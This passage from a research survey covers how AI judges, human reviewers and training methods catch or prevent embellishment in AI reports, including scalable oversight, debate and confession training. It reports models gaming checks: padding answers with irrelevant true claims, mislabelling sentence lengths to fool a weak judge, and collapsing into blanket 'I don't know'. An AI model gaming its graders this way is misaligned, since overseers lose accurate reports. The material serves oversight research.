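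*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Each judge therefore overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer. According to Kohli, this research covered more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on some benchmarks. Using a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make such decisions, and found that the two types tended to make errors in the same places.

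Litvak's results look more hopeful, since the pooled systems caught 93 errors and the best single system caught 71. Pooling keeps an error that only one reviewer spots, whereas a vote would drop it if two others missed it. But pooling also keeps every reviewer's false alarms.

The eleven pooled systems still all missed the same 7 in 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, at the rates Litvak reports, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would be about 1 in 6,500. Some errors are harder to catch than others, which would produce part of this overlap even without common training. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the gain from pooling came from using different models.

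AI reviewers also resemble each other in what they do notice. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 21% of possible pairings, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. No human reviewer had raised about a quarter of the AI criticisms, so an AI reviewer added more to a human panel than to another AI.

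### Judging one's own output

The overlap is greatest when a model checks its own text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from four developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors and ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. A model could rank its own answer highly because the answer was good, so the researchers compared its ranking with the average ranking the other seven models gave the same answer.

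All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Revealing the models' names slightly reduced the difference, so the models weren't favouring an answer because of the name on it. In longer conversations with simulated patients, the difference was about half as large.

AI judges can favor their own writing even when they check it against specific criteria, which seem to leave less room for taste than ranking answers does. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with yes-or-no criteria that a computer program can settle, such as whether a text contains no commas. When a text had failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if they had written it themselves. On these criteria, the effect was statistically clear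 for only two of the twelve judges, but on a set of programming problems it was clear for most of them.

The most extreme case was GPT-5, which was 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own programs as in those of unrelated models. Even so, 97% of its verdicts on the programming problems were right. The bias may also come less from favouritism than from repeated mistakes, since a model that misunderstood a problem when writing the program will probably misunderstand it again when checking. A panel of five models reduced the bias but did not remove it.

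None of these studies tested whether a model can check its own report against a source. If the same pattern holds for that task, the model that inferred a nursery from the cot would be a poor choice to review that sentence.

### Embellishments that never vary

A checker can also test a report without a source by having the model write the text several times and marking whatever changes between versions, on the theory that a model will invent something different each time. This would have worked for Kalai's birthday, for which the model gave three different dates.

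It would probably fail for the nursery. If the cot leads the model to write "nursery" in all ten versions, the agreement makes the claim look reliable. To measure how much this matters, Tan, Sun and colleagues (*Too Consistent to Detect*, 2025) asked four models trivia and science questions, took 15 extra answers to each, and separated the errors a model repeated every time from those that varied.

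Each detection method's score is how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where chance gives 0.5. The method that compares repeated answers scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between answers, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that the model repeated. Methods that used the model's own probabilities or internal activations also did worse on repeated errors. Varying errors were much rarer in larger models, but repeated ones were not. As models improve, repeated errors will therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

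*The Detectability Gap* (2026) also finds that repeated errors, which it calls "ghost" hallucinations, are harder to detect than varying ones, which it calls "flickering".

A different model can help catch errors that one model keeps repeating. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error every time on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time. When Tan and colleagues added a second model's internal activations to their detector, it became better at finding repeated errors in every setting they tried.

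Different tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that strong models share most of their errors. If two judges both choose wrongly between two answers, they have made the same error, whereas a trivia question can have hundreds of wrong answers. Tan and colleagues also counted an overlap only if both models gave the same wrong answer in every sample, and they tested older models. Guessing about a cot may be more like choosing between two answers, because so few guesses come to mind.

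### Reviewers that embellish

An AI reviewer's review is itself a report on a source, the paper or note, so it can contain embellishments too. For some of the reviews, Alharbi gave both models only the text of a paper and told them to write "not assessable" in the field for figures. Half of these reviews described figures that the models had never received. This is similar to AI scribes writing up physical examinations after telephone calls, because reviews of research papers normally discuss the figures and the form had a field for them.

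Stronger models make more accurate criticisms, but still get some wrong. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the scientists judged 86% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, 84% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 82% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper. A system that makes fifty, as GPT-5.5 did for Litvak, might include a larger share of doubtful ones.

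When the AI criticisms were correct, the scientists tended to find them more important than those of the best human reviewer. GPT-5.2 had 60% of its criticisms pass all three tests of correctness, importance and evidence, compared with 48% for that reviewer. Most of the incorrect criticisms occurred because the models didn't know the customs of a subfield, lost track of long papers and their supplements, or exaggerated minor issues.

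Exaggerating a minor issue embellishes its significance, and a busy author or editor may not notice. Source-checking models also invent problems. Some of the false alarms that Peisakhovsky and colleagues examined concerned statements that appeared in neither the summary nor the source. More often, the models flagged omissions from the summary, although they were instructed to check only what it contained.

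Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *CoCoReviewBench* that AI reviewers are less often correct than human ones and are prone to hallucination. But their study of 3,900 conference papers shows that human reviews are far from a perfect standard. In about three quarters of the papers, the authors disputed at least one criticism, and the final summary of the reviews then indicated that the criticism was wrong. Most of these disputes arose because a reviewer had misunderstood the paper or missed a detail in it. Language models classified the disputes, so the exact share is uncertain.

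## Human reviewers with AI help

People and AI models both miss many errors, but not always the same ones, so researchers have tried combining them. Much of this work belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI whose output people can't easily check unaided. Usually, another AI helps the human reviewer. This assumes that judging the AI's help is easier than doing the whole check alone. For example, a programmer who couldn't find a bug in a long program may recognize it once someone points to the line.

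### Critics for summaries and code

In an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*) trained a model to write criticisms of summaries. Paid workers listed every flaw they could find in summaries of fairly long passages. Other workers had written some of these summaries to contain a flaw that was hard to detect. Some reviewers also saw up to eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it.

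The model's help might have led reviewers to make false complaints, so the workers who had planted the flaws also judged the complaints. They considered 71% valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra complaints were about as sound as the rest. Most of the extra complaints were minor or concerned things the summary had left out. The number of inaccuracies found, the category closest to embellishment, rose only modestly.

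Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar test on computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. Ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise code, both caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per program.

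Both models also reported nonexistent bugs or raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. The more problems a model listed, the more real bugs it caught and the more it invented. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's list and could delete items, their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than reviews by people working alone.

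CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer along with the criticism, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without criticisms, a second rater lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. The gap overstates how much the criticism itself helped, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Even so, the result shows that some faulty answers in the training data had been rated flawless.

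### Dividing the work by confidence

Adding a person may not help if an AI reviewer is already more accurate than people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this problem at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users. Trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. When 475 people recruited online checked the sentences by searching the web, they agreed with the label 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among each sentence's checkers agreed with the label 80.6% of the time (84.7% in the paper's appendix), and an AI fact-checker agreed 87.7% of the time.

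Like SAFE, the AI fact-checker checks each claim by searching the web. It also quotes its evidence word for word and explains its reasoning. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results, and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. For instance, if 20 of 33 remaining runs gave the verdict "accurate", the final verdict would be "accurate" with 61% confidence.

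Jain and colleagues kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human vote for the other 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human vote was right 71.3% of the time.

People did better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was between 50% and 62%, because these were chosen for being hard for the AI. Its confidence was fairly well calibrated, so many of its verdicts in that range should be wrong. People also found these sentences harder than average, with accuracy about 9 points lower than on the full set, but what confused the AI did not always confuse them. The AI's accuracy was 27 points lower.

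The effect on overall accuracy is

gain = share of sentences given to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those sentences)

The gain here is 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points, which raises accuracy from the AI's 87.7% to 89.3%. Giving people every sentence would have lowered accuracy by 7 points. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

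### What to show the reviewer

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people judge the 280 sentences, even though it was worse at judging them than people were. They compared nine forms of help with no help, using separate groups of about 70 people each. The table shows how often individuals were right, and splits the sentences by whether the AI's own verdict was right, even where people didn't see that verdict.

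| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| AI debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(The 45% is not in the paper but follows from the other figures in its row. One of the paper's captions gives 69.3% for people without help, but the split figures agree with 67.3%.)

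Search results with quoted evidence were the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Reasoning with verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people over-relied on it and did much worse than they would have done alone, even though the display included several warnings that the AI could be misleading.

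A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even without the reasoning. A wrong verdict by itself lowered accuracy, but not by enough to rule out chance. Search results without the selected quotations made no measurable difference, so people seem to have benefited from having the relevant lines picked out.

The AI may sometimes have found the right page and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. A person who saw only the quotation could then reach the right answer, which would explain why evidence did no harm when the AI's verdict was wrong. The overall gain from evidence (p = 0.023) is uncertain, though, because the study tested nine forms of help and one of them could appear to work by chance.

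In the debate, people saw two complete cases side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The debate had only one round, and its effect on people's accuracy was not statistically clear. The researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides, and the debate was twice as long as the next longest form of help, so some people may have skipped it.

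Paying for accuracy had reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments, but it did not here. Some participants could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw reasoning and verdicts still relied too much on wrong ones. People also took longer per sentence with every form of help than with none.

### What practice changed

The first tests of evidence collected too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so Jain and colleagues repeated that version with 264 people. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining those votes with the AI's verdicts on the remaining sentences gave an accuracy of 91.3%, the highest in the study.

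However, people from earlier rounds could join this one, so some had practised. In a later round, individuals without help got 82.7% of all the sentences right, compared with 75.1% at the start, which shows how much practice could matter. The table compares the rounds, using majority votes for the 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the others.

| Who judged the 280 sentences | Combined accuracy |
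|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| People without help, first round | 89.3% |
| People with evidence, some of them practised | 91.3% |
| People without help, later round | 90.3% |
| People with evidence, later round | 90.5% |
| People with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, later round | 88.9% |

Evidence made no statistically clear difference in the later round, so much of the apparent gain from evidence, from 89.3% to 91.3%, may have come from practice. The later round also had fewer votes per sentence, and more votes might have raised its totals slightly.

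Practised people did worse with the full display of evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. On the 280 sentences, individuals were right 70.0% of the time with the display and 74.1% without any help. Even with the display, they were more accurate than the AI on those sentences, so they still improved the combined result. But an organisation that tested the display on beginners and then kept it for years could end up making its reviewers less accurate.

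### Passages or explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* found a similar pattern in another fact-checking experiment. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, judged claims that other people had deliberately made hard to check. ChatGPT's explanations supported the right verdict on 78% of the claims. People were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with passages from Wikipedia, and 74% with an explanation. They took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages.

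The similar averages conceal a large difference in what happened when the explanation was wrong:

| What people saw | Right when the explanation was right | Right when the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People given the passages and a wrong explanation did no better, and possibly worse, than people given only the passages, so the explanation seems to have interfered with their use of the evidence, though the groups were small. Seeing arguments for both sides protected people from wrong explanations, but made them less accurate when a single explanation would have been right.

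The best form of help therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is q, people's average accuracy would be

- with an explanation: 87q + 35(1 − q)
- with passages: 79q + 54(1 − q)

The two are equal at q ≈ 0.70. With a more accurate AI, explanations would give the higher average if people relied on them to the same degree. But a reviewer's job is to catch the AI's mistakes, and *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* found that explanations made people worse at catching them.

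### Checking answers against an article

Those experiments concerned whether statements were true of the world. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can check an AI's answers against a source, which is closer to detecting embellishment. They gave 162 people answers to questions about three news articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it recommended. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three passages selected by a search program, and a third had an AI's explanation of the answer.

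Average accuracy was similar in the three groups, from 80.8% with the explanation to 85.7% with the full article. People with the explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers, though only 70% were correct. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the published averages are enough to estimate how many errors each group caught.

| What people had | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | Seconds per answer |
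|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | About 74% | About 9% | 46 |
| Three passages | About 81% | About 16% | 33 |
| AI explanation | About 40% | About 2% | 25 |

These estimates imply similar sensitivity in every group (d′ between 1.8 and 2.0). The explanations hardly changed how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, but they made people much less suspicious. Because most answers were correct, a reviewer who accepted nearly everything could miss more than half the errors and still have respectable average accuracy.

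The experiment probably exaggerates the harm from explanations. The researchers asked the AI to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, and told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. An AI that looked for errors would have supported fewer wrong answers.

Many of the wrong answers also contradicted the article, for example by placing a Scottish study in Canada, so they were not embellishments. One wrong answer was closer to an embellishment. The article recommended feeding predators elsewhere to keep them away from the nests of a rare grouse, and the answer added restrictions on hunting permits and a public education campaign. On lists and summaries like this one, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with an explanation. Three passages may not be enough to check a list whose items are spread across the source.

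### Longer debates

Debate has done better in other experiments than in the DeepMind study. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, usually over several rounds, and a judge decides which is right. Supporters of the method hope that a false answer is harder to defend than to refute.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 with help from AI debates or a single AI adviser. Each debate had three rounds, and the judges could question both sides. Accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% after them. With the single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. When people began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, they gave it up about half the time.

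*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, in which 507 people judged claims about little-known science and technology. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. When several people judged the same debate, their confidence-weighted vote was right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

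Debate did not reliably help AI judges in the same study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to debate. It also cites research in which debate was the most successful of four oversight methods, though all four became less successful as the supervised AI grew stronger.

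A single adviser that is wrong half the time is also easy to beat, because anyone who trusts it completely will score 50%. Real models are usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic comparison. They told 192 people that an AI was right most of the time, and let them question it about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI's answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

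People reached 71% accuracy, less than if they had accepted the AI's answer every time. Those who first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers did better on questions the AI got wrong but somewhat worse on questions it got right, as with the two-sided explanations of ChatGPT's claims. They showed no clear gain overall.

For reviewing reports, it may matter most whether the judge can read the source. Carro and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, judges did not consistently do better with debate than by answering directly. A reviewer with the one-page house record can read all of it and may not need a debate. A reporter with 300 documents on the TikTok litigation can't read them all, so a debate might help by pointing to the relevant ones.

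### From facts on the web to embellishments

People became too trusting when they saw an AI's reasoning and verdicts, both when checking facts on the web and when checking answers against an article. This is the finding most likely to carry over to embellishments. A reviewer who reads an AI's argument that a cot shows the back room to be a nursery would probably be less inclined to object.

The benefit of quoted evidence is harder to apply to embellishment, because the DeepMind study measured factuality. People were instructed to treat a claim as accurate if no reputable source contradicted it. They could also call a sentence "unsupported", which counted as inaccurate, but they looked for support on the web and had no source record or transcript to check it against. An embellishment that is true, such as the name Ryugu in the asteroid summary, should therefore pass.

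A search about a private house could find many pages about cots in nurseries and 1930s terraces with small back bedrooms. Those pages would show that a nursery is plausible, which the reviewer already knew, but not that this record supports the claim that there was one.

A tool for reviewing reports would have to quote the source instead, but the source has no line to quote for "young". A search program like the one Irons and colleagues used ranks passages by how closely their words match the answer, so it would return the three closest passages even if none of them supported the claim. The reviewer would then have to decide whether the source contained no support or the program had failed to return it.

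Dividing the work by confidence would also miss the errors that a model makes in every run. If the model accepts "nursery" in all 50 runs, its confidence will be 100% and no person will check the sentence.

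## Preventing it in training and in the form of the report

Reviewers would have less to catch if models didn't write guesses as fact. Developers can discourage this by changing what training rewards, and people who order reports can change how the model writes them and what form they take. Most of these remedies have reduced unsupported claims in tests, but many also let the model score well simply by saying less or committing to nothing.

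### Rewards for claims that pass a check

Developers can check answers claim by claim during training and use the results as a reward. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Like SAFE, their checker searched Google for evidence. The original version of the checker took about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for training, but running many steps at once cut this to under five seconds.

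Their reward has three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so the first part is roughly the share of claims that are supported. The second part rewards detail. B is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 if not. λ sets the weight given to detail, and μ sets the weight given to the judge's preference.

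The table shows the results for different versions of this reward, averaged over six sets of questions. For the last column, GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's.

| What training rewarded | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
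| Share supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share supported and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share supported and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest share of supported claims wrote the least popular answers, because it had learned to pad them with true but irrelevant statements. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, then recited correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues chose the version trained with rewards for both support and preference as their main model. It made half as many unsupported claims as the original model and more supported ones.

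Nobody checked these answers by hand. The final scores came from a slower version of the checker used in training, so they may partly reflect the model having learned that checker's quirks. The checker compared claims with the web, so training rewarded factuality rather than faithfulness.

### A reward for the house report

A simple reward for faithfulness could give one point for each claim the record supports and subtract three for each claim it doesn't. The table applies this to some possible reports on the 1930s terrace.

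| Report | Supported | Unsupported | Share supported | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence about the young family | 1 | 5 | 17% | −14 |
| "The house has a back room" | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Everything in the record | 7 | 0 | 100% | 7 |
| Everything in the record, plus "the back room is a nursery" | 7 | 1 | 88% | 4 |
| Everything in the record, plus five trivial claims | 12 | 0 | 100% | 12 |

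A reward based only on the share of supported claims can score a single remark about the back room as highly as a full report. Counting points fixes that, but it also rewards padding, such as a statement that the cot and the sewing machine are in the same room. Chen and colleagues used the judge's preference to discourage padding.

Adding a claim raises the model's score on average if the checker is more than 75% likely to accept it, the same threshold as in the exam scoring with a penalty of 3. But here the claim needs support from the record, so even a true guess about the occupants loses three points. This depends on a strict checker. If the checker accepts every guess in the family sentence except "young", adding the sentence to the full report earns four points and loses three, so the model learns to embellish.

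A model can also earn points by hedging. A checker that accepts "the back room may be a nursery" might also accept "the house may contain a piano", since nothing in the record rules out a piano. But if hedged claims earn nothing, training doesn't reward useful guesses. The scorer could give credit only when a guess cites the record entry that supports it, though it would still have to judge whether a cot is enough evidence of a nursery.

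*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses an all-or-nothing reward, given only if the checker finds nothing incorrect in an answer. The paper argues that this stops clever phrasing or extra length from offsetting an error. Of the training methods it compares, this one reduced hallucination most consistently. Training on an AI judge's ratings of general quality increased hallucination in long answers. An all-or-nothing reward could also favour short reports. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, a report with ten claims passes 60% of the time and one with thirty passes 21% of the time. But the training kept the model close to its original behaviour, which should limit how much it can shorten its answers.

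### Pairs with inserted errors

Developers can also show the model what to avoid. For *TrueBrief*, a JPMorgan Chase study, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) took good summaries and made a faulty copy of each. They replaced names and similar items with false ones, then paraphrased one or more sentences to add information that the source didn't contain. In each training pair, the good summary was the "chosen" text and the faulty copy was the "rejected" one.

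They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. If π is the probability that the model in training gives a text, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, DPO tries to increase

log [π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − log [π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]

Everything before the first difference between the two texts cancels out. If both begin "The back room has a sewing machine and a cot", and the rejected one continues "for the new baby", the training acts on what comes after "cot".

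The table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning, which uses only the good summaries. The scores are the share of statements that GPT-4o judged faithful. Model sizes are in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Size of model | Original | Fine-tuned on good summaries | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
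| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The pairs helped the two smallest models but gave the larger ones no benefit beyond ordinary fine-tuning, and even the 7-billion-parameter model is small by current standards. The larger models had little room to improve on this measure, so a harder test might still show a benefit.

The kind and amount of error in the rejected text also mattered. For the smallest model, using only false names gave a score of 0.71, slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Adding a little unsupported detail raised the score to 0.77, but adding a lot gave 0.71 again. Lakara and colleagues think that a heavily altered text teaches the model to prefer the style of the chosen text instead of learning to stay with the source. A model could do well on the training pairs by recognising how the inserted sentences sound, but it might still write "nursery" because that sounds like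 its ordinary prose.

Very short summaries scored well on faithfulness, so Lakara and colleagues also scored completeness. The smallest model's completeness rose from 2.57 to 2.66 out of 5, which suggests that its faithfulness didn't improve merely because it left things out.

### Credit for admitting ignorance

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a training reward that scored "I don't know" above a wrong answer. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer −1. The model wrote several answers to each question, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If one answer in a group is wrong and another is "I don't know", this reward favours "I don't know" over the wrong answer, whereas a reward that gives both −1 doesn't distinguish between them.

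The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model also had search results to read.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| "I don't know" scores −1, like a wrong answer | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| "I don't know" scores 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Giving the model credit for "I don't know" halved its wrong answers but lowered its correct ones by 3.7 points. The drop was larger on harder questions, such as those in MuSiQue, which each require several facts. There the model declined to answer 69% of the time and got 15.0% right, compared with 26.1% when declining earned no credit.

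A model could go further and decline every question, which guarantees a score of 0. *KARL* (2026) reports that training with these fixed rewards can collapse in this way. Early on, many groups of answers contain only wrong answers and admissions of ignorance, so training keeps making admissions more likely. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", they all score the same and the model can't learn anything from them. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proves that a similar collapse occurs under certain conditions, even though penalising errors would be the right policy for a perfectly rational test-taker. The paper says this is consistent with the success of Wei and colleagues, who used a mild penalty and whose training questions probably didn't meet those conditions.

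With a penalty of 1, answering raises the expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so a model that is 60% sure of the nursery still does better on average by stating it. Like the exam penalty, the reward ignores whether the source supports the answer. Writing "not recorded" under every heading of a report would be the equivalent of declining every question. A scorer can prevent that only by also checking for omissions, which is harder for AI judges than checking for additions.

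### Confessions

A model that still embellishes might also be trained to report it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second statement after its answer. This "confession" lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score never affects the reward for the answer. A model can therefore keep any reward it got by cheating and earn another for admitting it.

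Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model should do better by confessing honestly than by lying. Suppose the model can fool the confession's judge half the time by denying a lapse. It still does better by admitting the lapse if the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time. The judge is likely to accept them that often when the model knows what it did and can point to the evidence.

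In one experiment, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which fooled a weak AI judge. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly every failure.

Across OpenAI's tests, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. If that is a share of all answers, the share of lapses it failed to confess was higher. For example, it would be 8.8% if half of the answers had a lapse. Barak and colleagues found that training mainly changed confessions about real lapses. The model became more likely to name the instruction it had broken and less likely to say it was unsure. However, results varied between tests and seemed to get worse on one.

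Confessions are less promising for embellishment than for deliberate cheating. OpenAI found that when confessions missed a lapse, it was almost always because the model was confused or didn't realise it had made a mistake. A model that treats "nursery" as an ordinary description of a room with a cot won't report the word as an embellishment. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer honestly only the questions people thought to ask, so the prompt would have to cover whether every statement is in the record. A confession that lists vague doubts about everything might satisfy a lax judge but would not help a reviewer. Confessions also don't stop the model from embellishing the report, so they only help if someone reads them.

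### Checking during and after writing

Some remedies work while the model writes, without changing its training. Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, trained a small checker to judge whether an unfinished text could still become one that the source supports. If the source mentions only a cot in the back room, "The back room has a" passes because "cot" could come next, but "The back room serves as a nursery" fails.

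At each step, the checker gives every likely next token a probability p that the text would still be supportable. If p is below 0.5, the token's score changes to

new score = old score + λ × log [p/(1 − p)]

The logarithm is negative here, so the token becomes less likely, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows how the scores of three Llama models changed on BBC news articles. A larger automatic checker judged whether the article supported each sentence of the summary.

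| Size of model | Sentences supported, without the checker | Sentences supported, with it | Increase in writing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 66.7% | 74.8% | 2.8 times |
| 3 billion | 76.2% | 82.4% | 1.8 times |
| 8 billion | 81.5% | 87.0% | 1.4 times |

The gains are encouraging given that the small checker is unreliable. Its F1 was 47.6 out of 100 on summaries in which people had marked the errors, and it did even worse near the start of a sentence.

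The method can also fail when every likely continuation is an embellishment. In the invented count of sentences that begin "The back room serves as", 99 of 100 named a use, and 60 of those uses were "a nursery". If the checker gives each use p = 0.2 and λ is 1, the weight of each use falls to a quarter of what it was, and "a nursery" is still the most likely continuation at 58%. The method keeps several drafts going at once, so it might still choose one that doesn't contain this sentence. It also needs the model's internal scores, which aren't available for many commercial models.

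A revising pass works on the finished draft. *AgenticSum* first selects the parts of a clinical record that seem most relevant and has a model summarise them. It then flags sentences that the full record doesn't support, or that the model wrote with little attention to the record, and has the model rewrite them. The cycle repeats until it flags nothing new, the attention scores settle or it reaches a set limit.

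Twenty-three people, only some of them with medical degrees, compared drafts and revisions of three clinical notes and rated the severity of hallucination at 3.7 to 4.1 out of 5 in the drafts and about 2 in the revisions. All three drafts were known to contain errors, so the comparison shows that the revision pass can repair a bad draft, but not how much it improves a typical one. On a large set of hospital records, an AI judge's ratings differed less, averaging 1.88 for the full system and 2.11 for a plain Llama model.

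Rewriting can also remove a sound claim, because the model revises from selected parts of the record and the evidence for the claim may be in a part left out. The attention measure can miss an embellishment such as "nursery", because the model may well have been attending to the cot when it wrote the word. The separate check for support would then have to catch it.

### Separate fields for facts and guesses

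People who order reports usually can't retrain the model, but they can specify a format. In *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, Bahamonde (2026) argues that a medical note separates what someone observed, inferred and verified, and that AI hallucinations blur these distinctions. The house report could separate them too. In this version, the numbers refer to the record's entries for the building (1), the table and chairs (2) and the back room (3).

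| Heading | Observed | Inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | A 1930s terraced house (1) | | |
| Furniture | A table with two chairs (2) | | |
| Back room | A sewing machine and a cot (3) | A small child may sleep here, because of the cot (3). Someone may sew here, because of the sewing machine (3). | What the room is for |
| Occupants | | Someone may live here, because the house has furniture (2, 3) | Whether anyone lives here, and if so, their number, ages and relationship |

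The reviewer can now check each observation against one entry and each inference against its stated reason. No entry supports "young", so the model has to leave it out, invent a citation or attach one that doesn't fit. The housing officer can also see from the empty space under "Observed" that nobody recorded any occupants, which the original sentence hid.

Precise citations may save only a modest amount of time. In the test by Irons and colleagues, selected passages saved people about 13 seconds per answer, but the articles were short, so the saving might be larger in a long file.

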